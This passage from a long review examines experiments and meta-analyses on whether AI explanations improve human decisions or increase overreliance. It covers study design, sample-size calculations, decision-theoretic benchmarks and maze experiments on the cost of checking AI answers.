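| Share of people who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

The prediction task showed no difference in performance between the two explanations, but people making decisions recovered from many more of the AI's errors when they saw similar plates. They still preferred the other explanation, while people in the prediction task preferred similar plates. If both gaps in the last two rows are real, similar plates lead to better decisions only when the AI is less than about 83% accurate. This threshold is very rough because the three-point gap was not statistically significant.

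The researchers argue that forward simulation forces people to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can ignore it. In a third study, 11 people made the decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Thinking aloud may have made them study the explanations too, though the evidence from such a small group is only suggestive. The two main experiments also differed in pay ($2 and $5) and in whether people saw the true fat content, so the reversal may have other causes.

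Later work gives little reason to expect prose explanations to avoid these problems. In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that language-model explanations increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as reliance on right ones.

### Experiments at work

Field experiments test people doing their own jobs rather than volunteers. DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues (2022), in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making*, studied fashion company employees who decided how many products to send to each store. Some used a model whose workings they could understand, and others used an opaque model that performed about equally well. When employees felt very uncertain, those with the opaque model accepted more of its recommendations and performed better. Interviews suggested that users of the interpretable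 model overestimated how well they understood it, and so rejected recommendations they should have followed. This is the opposite of the error in the apartment experiments, where people who could see the formula corrected the model too little.

In *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?*, Wan, Belo and Zejnilović (2022) worked with counsellors at a European public employment agency. The counsellors saw a model's estimate of each client's risk of long-term unemployment, then kept or changed it and rated their confidence. In three job centres, the screen also listed the six features that contributed most to the estimate. When those features matched what the counsellors already treated as important, their confidence rose relative to the other cases.

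The participants were professionals with real clients, and the comparison group saw the prediction without the explanation. But the study measured confidence rather than accuracy, which nobody could check at the time because long-term unemployment means at least twelve months without work. The researchers also randomised whole job centres, and there were only six. Six centres can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in 20. Wan and colleagues report stronger significance because their test shuffled individual assessments instead of centres. They argue that differences between centres probably didn't cause the effect, since it was larger when they compared cases with a bigger difference in overlap. This is reasonable evidence, but it is weaker than randomising hundreds of counsellors separately would provide.

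An employer also cannot ethically plant errors in decisions about real clients. Overreliance is therefore easier to study in laboratory experiments, even though their participants have less at stake.

### Do long experiments cause overreliance?

Laboratory participants often judge 20 to 50 similar cases in a row. They may get tired and start accepting whatever the AI suggests. If so, the long series of cases causes some of the overreliance these studies find.

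*Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?* (Zhang, Tong and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 47 participants identified the occupations of 50 people from short biographies, with help from an AI. The AI made one mistake in every block of five. Some participants did all 50 in one sitting, while others did ten short sessions at least an hour apart. Half of the groups also saw the words that had most influenced the AI.

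Overreliance generally rose by about 1.5 percentage points per block, or roughly 13 points from the first block to the last. People also spent less time on each biography. Splitting the task into short sessions did not clearly help, and one analysis found more overreliance in those groups. Participants complained about the number of sessions, so the shorter format may have been just as tiresome. People may also have come to trust the AI as they saw more of its right answers, which could happen at work too. The study could not separate these possible causes, and with about 12 people per group, it was too small to show whether AI explanations made the increase steeper.

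If overreliance rises equally during a session with and without explanations, the comparison between the groups is still fair, but the absolute level is harder to apply to other settings. A rate measured near the end of a 50-case session may overestimate overreliance for a doctor who consults an AI twice a day, but could be about right for someone who works through a long queue of applications every morning.

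### Other threats to validity

Researchers' choice of cases affects the arithmetic in the last section and also whether the accuracy they report to participants holds for the cases shown. If they report only the model's accuracy on its test data, and that is higher than its accuracy on the study's cases, as in Cau and Spano's loan study, they encourage overreliance and then count it as a failure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* avoided this by choosing images on which the model's accuracy matched the stated 85%.

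Paying participants is a poor substitute for real stakes. A participant who receives a flat fee earns the most per hour by accepting every AI answer, while a loan officer may have to justify a bad loan. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies of AI-assisted decisions by crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. Of the 88 that described the parts of their payment, 47 combined a fixed amount with a bonus. Researchers rarely explained how they had chosen the amounts.

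Crowdworkers also tend to know less about the task. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed used novices, and that seven simulated the AI. Someone who has never assessed a loan may not recognise a bad reason for declining one. If participants in such a study fail to catch errors, that is weak evidence of what an experienced loan officer would do with the same explanation.

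Many experiments reveal the correct answer after each trial, as Marusich and colleagues did, so participants can learn where the AI tends to fail. Loan officers, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and they never find out what would have happened to the applicants they declined. Participants still need to know what they are aiming for. *Underspecified Human Decision Experiments Considered Harmful* (2024) argues that researchers cannot call participants' decisions biased without having given them enough information to know what a good decision was.

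Experiments with few participants can miss real effects and exaggerate the ones they find. Measuring many outcomes makes false positives more likely. If an explanation does nothing and researchers test ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, they have about a 40% chance of getting at least one "significant" result. In the first apartment experiment, people were more confident in the two-feature model with the visible formula than in the eight-feature model with the hidden one, but this difference did not reappear in the second experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues had labelled this analysis as unplanned, so readers knew to be careful.

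Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and planned analyses in advance, lets readers distinguish planned analyses from exploratory ones. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026), though it is about experiments on AI systems, warns that without preregistration, the results of trying many analyses can pass for robust findings. Preregistration helps most when it covers the right question. Marusich and colleagues preregistered their tests of accuracy, overall reliance and calibration, but their comparison between right and wrong predictions was exploratory. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey of the field, finds limited rigour in many user studies and recommends standard reporting and validated measures.

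### A sound design for a two-option task

A bank testing explanations of an AI's "approve" or "decline" predictions could randomly assign people to one of three screens: the prediction alone, the prediction with a placebo explanation, or the prediction with the real explanation. The main comparison would be between the real explanation and the prediction alone. A smaller group could work without AI, to help show whether any of the other groups achieve complementary performance, meaning that they do better than both people alone and the AI alone.

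Each person would judge 40 past applications, of which the model got 30 right and 10 wrong. The bank would draw these at random from a larger pool so that the result does not depend on a few peculiar errors. It would put five of the wrong answers in each half to see whether overreliance grows. The bank would tell participants that the model is right on 75% of the cases they will see, and what each kind of mistake costs. They would earn a bonus for good decisions and get no feedback until the end. Ideally they would be loan officers. If the bank cannot recruit enough of them, it could train other people first and then repeat the study with a smaller group of officers.

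The preregistered main outcome would be the rate of following the AI's right answers minus the rate of following its wrong ones. Someone who follows 27 of the 30 right answers and five of the ten wrong ones scores 90 − 50 = 40 points, while someone who accepts everything scores zero. Unlike overall agreement, this score rises only if people get better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Decisions by the same person tend to be alike, as do decisions about the same application, so the analysis should account for both.

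For a rough sample size, let Δ be the smallest difference worth detecting and σ the standard deviation of people's scores. To have an 80% chance of detecting Δ at the 5% significance level, each group needs about:

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / Δ²

Suppose the bank wants to detect a difference of five points. Even if everyone were equally good at the task, scores would vary by chance, because each person sees only 40 cases. With typical rates of 90% and 50%, this contributes a variance of 0.9 × 0.1/30 + 0.5 × 0.5/10 = 0.028. If people's true ability also varies with a standard deviation of 20 points, that adds 0.04, so σ² is 0.068 and σ is about 26 points. The formula then gives about 430 people per group. The number of wrong answers that each person sees makes a large difference:

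| Right / wrong AI answers per person | People needed per group |
|---|---|
| 9 / 3 | about 840 |
| 30 / 10 | about 430 |
| 60 / 20 | about 340 |

With 80 cases per session instead of 40, each group would need about 90 fewer people, which is hardly worth the extra fatigue. If one participant in ten drops out or fails an attention check, the bank would need to recruit about 480 people per group.

Some experiments reach this scale. *The As-If Machine* aimed for 300 people per group to detect a difference of 0.23 standard deviations, slightly larger than the 0.19 in this example. *Explanation Navigator* (2026), a study of a conversational guide to AI explanations, planned for about 53 per condition, based on a calculation that this was enough to detect a medium-sized effect. With 40 people per group and the same assumptions as above, the bank could reliably detect only differences of about 16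 points or more. If a study that small found no effect, the explanation might still be helping people avoid one in ten of the AI's errors.

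## What explanations could add and what they add on average

When an experiment finds that an explanation made no difference, the explanation may have contained nothing helpful, or people may have failed to use what was helpful in it. To find out which, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, propose calculating how well anyone could decide with the information on the screen and comparing that with how well people actually decide.

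### The best possible decisions

Their framework describes a decision by its possible actions, the unknown fact that matters (the *state*) and a score for each combination of the two. A loan officer can approve or decline, the borrower will repay or default, and a correct decision might score 1 and a wrong one 0. The *rational-agent benchmark* is the average score of an ideal reasoner who knows exactly how the available information relates to the state and always picks the action with the highest expected score. If *V* is the information, *a* the action, *s* the state and *u* the score, the benchmark is:

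*R*(*V*) = E[ maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*) | *V*] ]

For each case, the reasoner takes the action with the highest expected score given the information about that case. The outer E averages the results over all cases. A reasoner who has no information about individual cases has to take the same action in all of them, which gives a baseline of *R*(∅) = maxₐ E[*u*(*a*, *s*)]. The *value of information* is *R*(*V*) − *R*(∅).

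In another invented example, 70 of every 100 applicants repay, so approving everyone is right 70% of the time. An ideal reasoner can use the files to separate the applicants into a group of 60, of whom 57 repay, and a group of 40, of whom 13 repay. Approving the first group and declining the second gives 57 + 27 = 84 correct decisions, so the information in the files raises accuracy by 14 percentage points. The ideal reasoner still gets 16 cases wrong because the files don't contain enough information to settle them.

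Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation computed from the inputs and the model's prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who already has both. The explanation can't raise the reasoner's score, because the reasoner could compute it without help, and it can't lower the score, because the reasoner can ignore it. The proof relies on David Blackwell's 1953 theorem about when one source of information is at least as useful as another for every possible decision.

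By the same argument, an ideal reasoner who has everything the model used gains nothing from the prediction itself. The proof doesn't cover explanations that bring in facts from elsewhere. Even an ideal reasoner could learn from a language model's rationale if it mentioned a court judgment against the applicant that wasn't in the file.

No loan officer is an ideal reasoner. The bank's model may have found patterns in a hundred thousand old loans that no officer has noticed, whereas the ideal reasoner already knows them all. As Guo and colleagues point out, anyone who expects an explanation of this kind to help is assuming that people don't learn everything they could from the information they have. That assumption is safe, but it means an explanation has to make up for some particular limitation in its reader.

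### How an explanation can help a limited reader

Suppose a record contains a long code and four entries, each equally likely to be "yes" or "no". The code determines which entry is the correct answer. An ideal reasoner works through the code, reads the right entry and is correct every time.

Suppose someone has no time for the code and can check only one entry. If they pick an entry at random, it is the deciding one 25% of the time, and their answer is certain to be right. Otherwise the entry is irrelevant, and their answer is right half the time. Their overall accuracy is 25% + 75% × 50% = 62.5%. A highlight on the deciding entry raises this to 100%, although it contains nothing they couldn't have worked out from the record. A highlight on any other entry lowers it to 50%.

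If the highlight is correct in a share *q* of records, a person who always follows it is right in (1 + *q*)/2 of them. So the highlight helps if it is correct more than a quarter of the time. The threshold is this low only because the person starts out with no idea where to look. Someone who could already find the deciding entry in 80% of records would do worse by following a highlight that was correct in 70%.

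The example also shows a limit of faithful explanations. Suppose an AI tries to work out the code, picks the deciding entry in 60% of records and gives that entry as its answer. It is then right 80% of the time. A perfectly faithful highlight marks the entry the AI used. When the person checks that entry, it always matches the AI's answer, even in the 20% of records where the AI is wrong. To catch any of these errors, the person needs some knowledge of which entries matter, as the officer who approved the nurse's loan had about job changes.

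Guo and colleagues describe several kinds of limited reader. Some take in only an imprecise version of the information, so an explanation may give them an easier way to reach the same conclusion. Others form the right beliefs but choose carelessly, and an explanation may help them judge how likely the prediction is to be correct. A reader who knows nothing about how the inputs relate to the outcome cannot judge either the prediction or the explanation, and can benefit only if the explanation contains direct information about the answer, such as the probability that the AI is right.

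### Three values of an explanation

The framework defines three quantities, and the table shows them for the invented bank. The bank's officers already see the model's answer, and 78% of their decisions are correct.

| Value | Definition | At the bank |
|---|---|---|
| **Theoretical** | Benchmark with all the case information, minus the baseline without it | 84 − 70 = 14 points |
| **Human-complementary** | The same benchmark, minus the best score an ideal reasoner could get from people's existing decisions alone | 84 − 78 = 6 points |
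| **Behavioural** | People's average score with the explanation, minus their score without it | 79 − 78 = 1 point |

The theoretical value depends only on the task, so it is the same for every explanation. If it is close to zero, treating all cases alike works nearly as well as studying them, and an explanation can add little. The human-complementary value subtracts what people already achieve on their own. At this bank, officers could gain at most six points from better use of the files, and they gained one with the explanation. Without the benchmark, a researcher might have compared that one point with the 22 points between 78% and 100%, most of which nobody could have gained.

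Guo and colleagues apply this to a medical decision, using hospital records and chest X-rays. The decision is whether to perform an invasive biopsy, and the better choice depends on whether the patient has heart dysfunction, which the researchers infer from blood tests. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 if not, while skipping it always scores 0.5. The theoretical value is about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline score, so explanations could improve decisions somewhat.

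They then generated feature attributions with two popular methods, LIME and SHAP, and two kinds of example: the most similar patient with the same prediction and the most similar one with a different prediction. An ideal reasoner could learn more about the disease from the examples alone than from the attributions alone, but all four were far less informative than the full record. The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions contained little information beyond how common the disease was. But the researchers simulated these biopsy decisions by applying a rule to findings in radiologists' reports, and real doctors' decisions might have left less room for improvement. No one used the explanations, so their behavioural value couldn't be measured.

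### An AI no better than its users

Experiments with real participants had already cast doubt on whether explanations improve decisions. Several early studies found that people made better decisions when the AI explained its advice, and researchers often cited these studies as a reason to build explainable systems. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) observed in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that these gains had appeared only where the AI alone was more accurate than both the person and the best team of person and AI. With such an AI, anything that makes people agree with it more often will tend to improve their decisions, whether or not they understand the explanation.

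The study therefore used an AI about as accurate as the participants. People judged whether beer reviews and book reviews were positive or negative, or answered multiple-choice questions from the LSAT. Some saw the AI's advice without an explanation. Others also saw an explanation of the AI's most likely answer, explanations of its two most likely answers, or a display that switched between the two formats. For the reviews, one group saw explanations by human experts.

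The people and the AI together did better than either alone, so participants were able to correct some of the AI's mistakes. But explanations did not increase this advantage. They made people more likely to accept the AI's recommendation whether it was right or wrong, which improved decisions when it was right but worsened them when it was wrong. *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020) reports a similar result from another experiment with two-option decisions. Predictions tended to help people, but explanations had no specific further benefit.

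This changed what researchers could expect from explanations, because Bansal's participants, unlike many earlier ones, had room to improve and an AI that could complement them. The experts' explanations did no better than the generated ones, so poor algorithms for generating explanations were not the obvious problem either. In a later reanalysis, Guo and colleagues found that the experts' explanations changed accuracy by 0.00 for both kinds of review, with an interval of about one point either way. The other formats changed it by between −2 and +1 points.

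The same reanalysis includes an experiment by Lai and Tan in which people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. Compared with showing the AI's answer alone, adding a heatmap over the words raised accuracy by 10 points, and adding similar reviews raised it by 8. A heatmap that highlighted random words raised it by 7. This placebo explanation suggests that most of the real heatmap's benefit had little to do with which words it highlighted. The remaining three points may be real, but the intervals overlap (7 to 13 points for the real heatmap and 3 to 10 for the random one). The AI was also much better at this task than the participants, who would have done better in every condition by accepting all its answers. Anything on the screen that made them more inclined to agree with the AI was therefore bound to help.

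An explanation can improve decisions even if it reveals nothing about the answer on its own. The highlight in the four-entry record doesn't hint at whether the answer is yes or no, yet it raises accuracy from 62.5% to 100%. This weakens the claim by Guo and colleagues that their framework would have predicted the disappointing result for beer and book reviews. They base that claim on a calculation that the explanations, taken on their own, contained almost no information that people's decisions didn't already reflect. They do allow that explanations can help in other ways, and they warn that those that score well on their own may not work best in practice. A low score should make researchers less optimistic about an explanation, but they still need an experiment to find out whether it helps.

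### Agreeing too often, or in the wrong cases

If people lose accuracy by following an AI's mistakes, whether making them more sceptical would help depends on where the loss comes from. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* divides the loss into *reliance loss*, which comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall, and *discrimination loss*, which comes from following it in the wrong cases.

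The paper separates reliance loss from discrimination loss by comparing the real person with two ideal decision-makers, one unrestricted and one that must follow the AI exactly as often as the person does when the person and the AI disagree, but can choose the best cases in which to do so. The reliance loss is the gap between the two ideal decision-makers, and the discrimination loss is the gap between the restricted one and the real person. The paper divides both losses by the most that an ideal combination of person and AI could gain over whichever does better alone.

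Anna and Boris, the two loan officers from the section on measurement, show the difference. Each disagreed with the AI on 30 of 100 applications, and the AI was right in 20 of these. Each switched to the AI's answer 18 times. For simplicity, we assume the files contain enough information to tell who is right in every disagreement.

| | Anna | Boris |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible accuracy (20 switches) | 90% | 90% |
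| Best possible with 18 switches | 88% | 88% |
| Actual accuracy | 82% | 76% |
| Better of officer alone and AI alone | 80% | 80% |
| Reliance loss | 2/10 = 20% | 2/10 = 20% |
| Discrimination loss | 6/10 = 60% | 12/10 = 120% |

Both officers switch almost exactly as often as they should, so advising them to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would barely help. Boris's losses add up to more than 100% because he does worse than he would if he accepted every AI recommendation.

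The paper finds much the same pattern in Bansal's LSAT data. Participants followed the AI somewhat more often than was ideal, but this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions, and no form of explanation significantly reduced either loss. The main calculation probably exaggerates the discrimination loss, because it treats every question as unique and so assumes the ideal decision-maker knows who is right each time. Some of that loss may come from uncertainty that nobody could have resolved. But a more cautious calculation, which grouped similar questions, led to the same conclusions.

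So the explanations did not provide the help that mattered most in this task. The paper suggests designing explanations to show where the AI is likely to succeed or fail. Methods such as LIME and SHAP instead describe how the AI reached its answer.

### The pooled evidence

A meta-analysis combines the results of many experiments, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. To compare different tasks, it expresses each effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's scores vary. If the standard deviation of people's accuracy is 12 percentage points, an effect of 0.5 means six more correct decisions per hundred.

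Haag combined 33 studies from 27 articles that measured how often people chose correctly in classification tasks. The comparison of explained AI advice with no AI support covers 4,589 participants, and the comparison with unexplained AI advice covers 7,706. Haag left out within-subjects experiments and forward simulation.

| Comparison | Effect (standard deviations) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
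| **Explained advice against no AI support** | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| **Explained advice against AI advice alone** | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Studies with low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Studies with some concerns | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| Studies with high risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attributions | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

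With a standard deviation of 12 points, explained advice adds about six correct decisions per hundred compared with no AI, but only about one compared with the AI's answer alone. The AI's answer evidently accounts for most of the gain, but subtracting one effect from the other would not give its exact benefit because the two comparisons draw on partly different studies.

An effect of 0.09 is also too small for ordinary experiments to detect. A study would need about 1,940 people per group to have an 80% chance of finding it, according to the sample-size formula for the bank's experiment. This may be why individual studies seem to contradict each other. When the true effect is this small, chance alone will make explanations appear helpful in some studies with 50 or 100 people per group and harmful in others.

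Even the small benefit is uncertain. The effect is larger in studies with weaker methods. Haag rated studies by "risk of bias", which refers to weaknesses in their methods, such as unclear randomisation or excluding participants after assigning them to groups, not to the stakes of the decision. In the 17 low-risk studies, the effect was 0.05 and not statistically significant. Without the four high-risk studies, the overall effect falls to 0.07 and its interval includes zero (−0.01 to 0.15). Haag was also fairly lenient, and rated studies as low-risk if their only fault was the lack of a published analysis plan.

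The reported interval may also be too narrow. The main comparison contains 68 effects from at most 33 studies, because many studies tested several explanations against the same control group. Haag divided the control group's size among those comparisons, which avoids counting its members more than once. But the significance test has 67 degrees of freedom, so it appears to treat the 68 effects as otherwise independent. Effects from the same laboratory, task and AI are likely to be similar, and a modest correction for this could make the result non-significant, since the lower end of the interval is 0.01.

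The evidence against a large average benefit is much stronger. The upper end of the interval is 0.16, or about two more correct decisions per hundred under the same assumption.

A test for differences between the three types of explanation found none (p = 0.49). The intervals for examples and counterfactuals are wide because fewer studies tested them, so the table doesn't show that only feature attributions work. *The Effect of Explainable AI-based Decision Support on Human Task Performance* (Haag, 2024), an earlier and smaller version of the analysis, combined 16 studies and found the same overall effect of 0.09, but its effects were 0.18 for examples, 0.17 for counterfactuals and only 0.06 for feature attributions. Because the ranking reversed when more studies were added, it is no basis for choosing a type of explanation.

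### Two other meta-analyses

*A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues, 2022) had reached a similar conclusion from nine articles. People did better with explained AI advice than with no AI advice, but the analysis found no effect of explanations compared with predictions alone. The two analyses are only partly independent, because they share some articles and Haag took some missing statistics from the 2022 analysis.

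The largest of the three is *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024). It covers 74 papers, which describe 106 experiments with separate groups of participants. These yield 370 effect sizes because an experiment could test several designs or measure several outcomes. Guo and colleagues describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies, which overstates the number of experiments more than threefold. Vaccaro and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for the similarity of results from the same experiment.

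On average, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations (0.53 to 0.74). But they did worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.23 (0.07 to 0.39), so the typical combination fell short of complementary performance. The first result may be somewhat inflated, because the analysis found signs that studies showing an improvement over people alone were more likely to be published.

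Whether the AI explained itself made no significant difference to either result. On this evidence, Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers spend less effort on explanations and more on dividing tasks between people and AI. However, their analysis is a weaker test of explanations than Haag's. Haag's studies randomly assigned people to see the same kind of advice with or without an explanation. In Vaccaro's analysis, each effect size compares a person-AI combination with a person or an AI working alone. The analysis then compares effect sizes for combinations with and without explanations, which often come from different experiments with different tasks. If researchers tend to add explanations when a task is hard, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

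### What a small average can hide

All three analyses measure how well people performed, so gains on right advice can cancel out losses on wrong advice. If an AI is right in 75% of cases, an explanation that makes people follow its right answers 3 percentage points more often and its wrong answers 9 points more often has zero net effect on accuracy, even though people catch fewer of the AI's errors. An explanation that nobody read would also have zero effect. Bansal's results look more like the first case than the second, but a pooled accuracy score doesn't show which one occurred.

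An average can also hide differences between studies. In Haag's comparison with AI-only advice, about half of the variation in results was beyond what chance would produce. Haag concludes that the effect of explanations depends heavily on the setting, and suggests that they help when their format suits the mental work the task requires. Haag may be right, but the pooled data offer little evidence for this. When Haag removed five unusual comparisons out of 68, the share of variation beyond chance fell from 50% to 15%, while the average effect stayed at about 0.10. Most of the studies are therefore compatible with a similar, very small benefit. The five exceptions might reveal conditions where explanations matter a great deal, or they might be flukes.

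Differences between tasks are much clearer for AI advice as a whole. Vaccaro and colleagues describe experiments by Cabrera and others that used the same interface and an AI that was 73% accurate on each task. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, still below the AI's own accuracy. People classifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, better than either alone. Across all the experiments Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people working with an AI beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI alone by 0.54 when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust their own answer. An explanation might therefore help people classify birds but not spot fake reviews, and an average over both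 tasks would show little effect.

The comparison group also matters. Haag counted advice as "AI-only" even if it came with a confidence score, as it did in Bansal's experiment with reviews, so the pooled effect mixes comparisons with and without a score. An explanation has less to add if a score such as "62% sure" already shows people which answers are doubtful.

Another possibility is that explanations help only once people have had a chance to learn from them. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined Vaccaro's 74 papers and recorded whether participants were given the correct answer after each case. The typical study had one session of about 30 cases, with no practice and no feedback of this kind. When people had explanations but no feedback, they and the AI together did worse than the better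 of the two working alone, by 0.31 standard deviations (interval 0.11 to 0.48). When they had both, the combination did better by 0.30, but the interval (−0.18 to 0.48) includes zero. In studies without explanations, feedback made no clear difference.

Berger and colleagues infer that people need feedback to learn when an explained answer is reliable. This could plausibly explain why most studies find that explanations add so little, but only 24 of the 370 effect sizes involve both explanations and feedback, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. The studies that provided feedback may have differed from the rest in other ways, although the direction of the result stayed the same after adjusting for each of the characteristics that Vaccaro and colleagues had recorded. Even if Berger and colleagues are right, their finding is of limited help to a bank whose officers wait years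 to see whether a loan was a mistake.

The averages mostly describe older kinds of explanation. Haag searched for feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and Vaccaro and colleagues included nothing published after June 2023, so neither analysis is a good guide to the effects of the written rationales that people now get from language models. Experiments on these rationales have had mixed results. Marusich and colleagues found no measurable change in accuracy, while Cohen and colleagues, in a much smaller study, found that people recovered from more of the AI's errors.

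## When explanations help people catch the AI's errors

Explanations may clearly help in some situations even if their average effect is close to zero. Whether people catch an AI's mistake depends partly on how hard its answer is to check, and an explanation can make checking much easier or make little difference.

### The price of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat overreliance as a choice rather than an unavoidable weakness of human thinking. Someone who receives an AI's answer can accept it, solve the case alone, or check the answer, perhaps using an explanation. Accepting takes no effort but lets the AI's mistakes through. People solve or check only if the effort seems worthwhile, a rough judgment they often make without noticing.

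Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents, the AI is right 80% of the time, and we measure effort in cents too. Someone who accepts every answer earns 40 cents per case on average. Someone who solves every case correctly earns 50 cents minus the effort of solving. Someone who checks every answer, recognises the wrong ones and solves only those cases correctly earns 50 cents minus the effort of one check and, on average, a fifth of the effort of solving.

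| Average gain per case, in cents | Accept | Solve | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy case (solving costs 5, checking 3) | 40 | 45 | **46** |
| Hard case, simple explanation (20 and 3) | 40 | 30 | **43** |
| Hard case, laborious explanation (20 and 15) | **40** | 30 | 31 |
| Hard case, simple explanation, answer worth 1 cent | **0.8** | −19 | −6 |

In the easy case, people do better to solve the problem than to accept the AI's answer, even without an explanation, so there is little overreliance to remove. In the hard case, people do best to accept the AI's answer if they have no explanation, but not if they have a simple one. Accepting is still best if the explanation takes almost as much work as the problem, or if little depends on the answer. The reading-comprehension task that Vasconcelos described to Stanford HAI resembles the third row, because checking the answer took about as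 much effort as reading the text.

For people who can solve the case, checking the AI's answer is better than accepting it if the effort of checking, valued in money, is less than (1 − *p*) × (*value of a right answer* − *effort of solving*), where *p* is the AI's accuracy. In the hard case, that limit is 6 cents. If the AI were right 98% of the time, the limit would be 0.6 cents, and even the simple explanation would no longer be worth reading. So as an AI improves, checking has to become easier for people to keep doing it. Designers can also make accepting take more effort, which is one way to understand *cognitive forcing*, an interface step that makes people think before they can accept the AI's answer.

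### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account with 731 online participants, who had to find which of a maze's four exits could be reached from the start. A simulated AI named an exit and was right about 80% of the time. People working alone in pilot studies were right 83.5% of the time. The main explanation was a route drawn from the start to the AI's exit. If the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants first practised with feedback and then worked without it.

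The first experiment varied the difficulty of the mazes. Some of its 340 participants worked on small and medium mazes (10 × 10 and 25 × 25 squares), and others on large ones (50 × 50). All of them saw the AI's answer, and half also saw the route. Seeing the route reduced overreliance on the large mazes and also seemed to improve accuracy there, although the researchers had not planned the accuracy analysis. The route made no credible difference on the small mazes, as they had predicted, or on the medium ones, where they had expected it to help.

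The result for large mazes is much more certain than the results for medium and small ones. The estimates appear to be on a log-odds scale. If so, the odds of following a wrong answer on a large maze were about 5.7 times higher without the route (interval 2.4 to 16). They were 2.5 times higher for medium mazes (0.7 to 8) and 1.2 times higher for small mazes (0.2 to 9). The route could therefore also have helped a lot on medium and small mazes, and the intervals overlap too much to show that its benefit grew with maze size.

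In the second experiment, 170 new participants received the same routes as written directions ("left, up, right, up…"), which they had to trace through the maze themselves. They followed more of the AI's wrong answers than people in the first experiment who had seen the route drawn, and the difference was clear on both medium and large mazes. In an exploratory comparison, written directions were no better than no explanation. Participants were not randomly assigned to see drawn or written routes, since the two groups came from separate experiments, but the recruitment rules were the same.

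The third experiment, which the researchers did not preregister, made errors on large mazes as obvious as possible. The drawn route stopped at the wall for 16 people and continued past it in blue for 15 others. Nobody who saw the blue line followed a wrong answer. But these 15 people faced only about three wrong answers each, so the experiment could easily have missed overreliance that affects one person in ten. A bigger problem is that a system able to colour its route blue at a wall has already detected the mistake. It could search for another route instead of leaving a person to reject the one it found. Still, the result shows that people will not follow an answer they know to be wrong, which counts against the idea that some overreliance is inevitable.

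In the fourth experiment, 114 participants earned one cent for each large maze they answered correctly in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They followed fewer of the AI's wrong answers when more money was at stake. The drawn route reduced overreliance compared with the AI's answer alone, which replicated the main result of the first experiment with new participants.

The fifth study measured how much 76 people valued the explanations. They repeatedly chose between 100 credits for solving a maze with only the AI's answer and a smaller payment for solving it with an explanation as well. The smaller payment fell each time they chose the explanation and rose each time they refused it. Its final amount showed how much pay they would give up for the explanation. They gave up about 17 more credits for a drawn route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for a drawn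 route than for written directions.

This fits the cost-benefit account, but people might also pay for an explanation because it makes them comfortable accepting an answer they haven't checked. The amount they pay doesn't distinguish between these motives. The experiments on errors are stronger evidence, and together they make a good case that people check more when checking is easy and the stakes are high. However, few explanations are as complete as those in the maze experiments, where anyone who followed the route could see every AI error.

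### Explanations that let people verify the answer

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the AI's answer. They compare solving a maze to a class of computing problems whose solutions seem to take very long to find but are quick to check, so the AI can do the search and leave the checking to the person.

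This division of work can make even a poor AI useful. In one of their examples, a person who classifies 80% of images correctly works with an AI that is right on 10%. If the explanations always show whether the AI is right, the person accepts the correct 10% and classifies the rest alone, for an accuracy of 10% + 90% × 80% = 82%. With the accuracy figures from the mazes, the same formula gives 80% + 20% × 83.5%, or about 97%, assuming that people find the AI's failures no harder than other mazes.

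Fok and Weld illustrate their argument with two explanations that look alike because both highlight text. In the first, the AI is asked where Albert Einstein was born, answers "Ulm", and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. A reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. In the second, the AI judges a film review to be positive and highlights its praise for the special effects and the theme, but the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. A reader can confirm that the highlighted praise is in the review and still accept the wrong answer. To check the answer, they would have to read the whole review, and then they would no longer need the AI.

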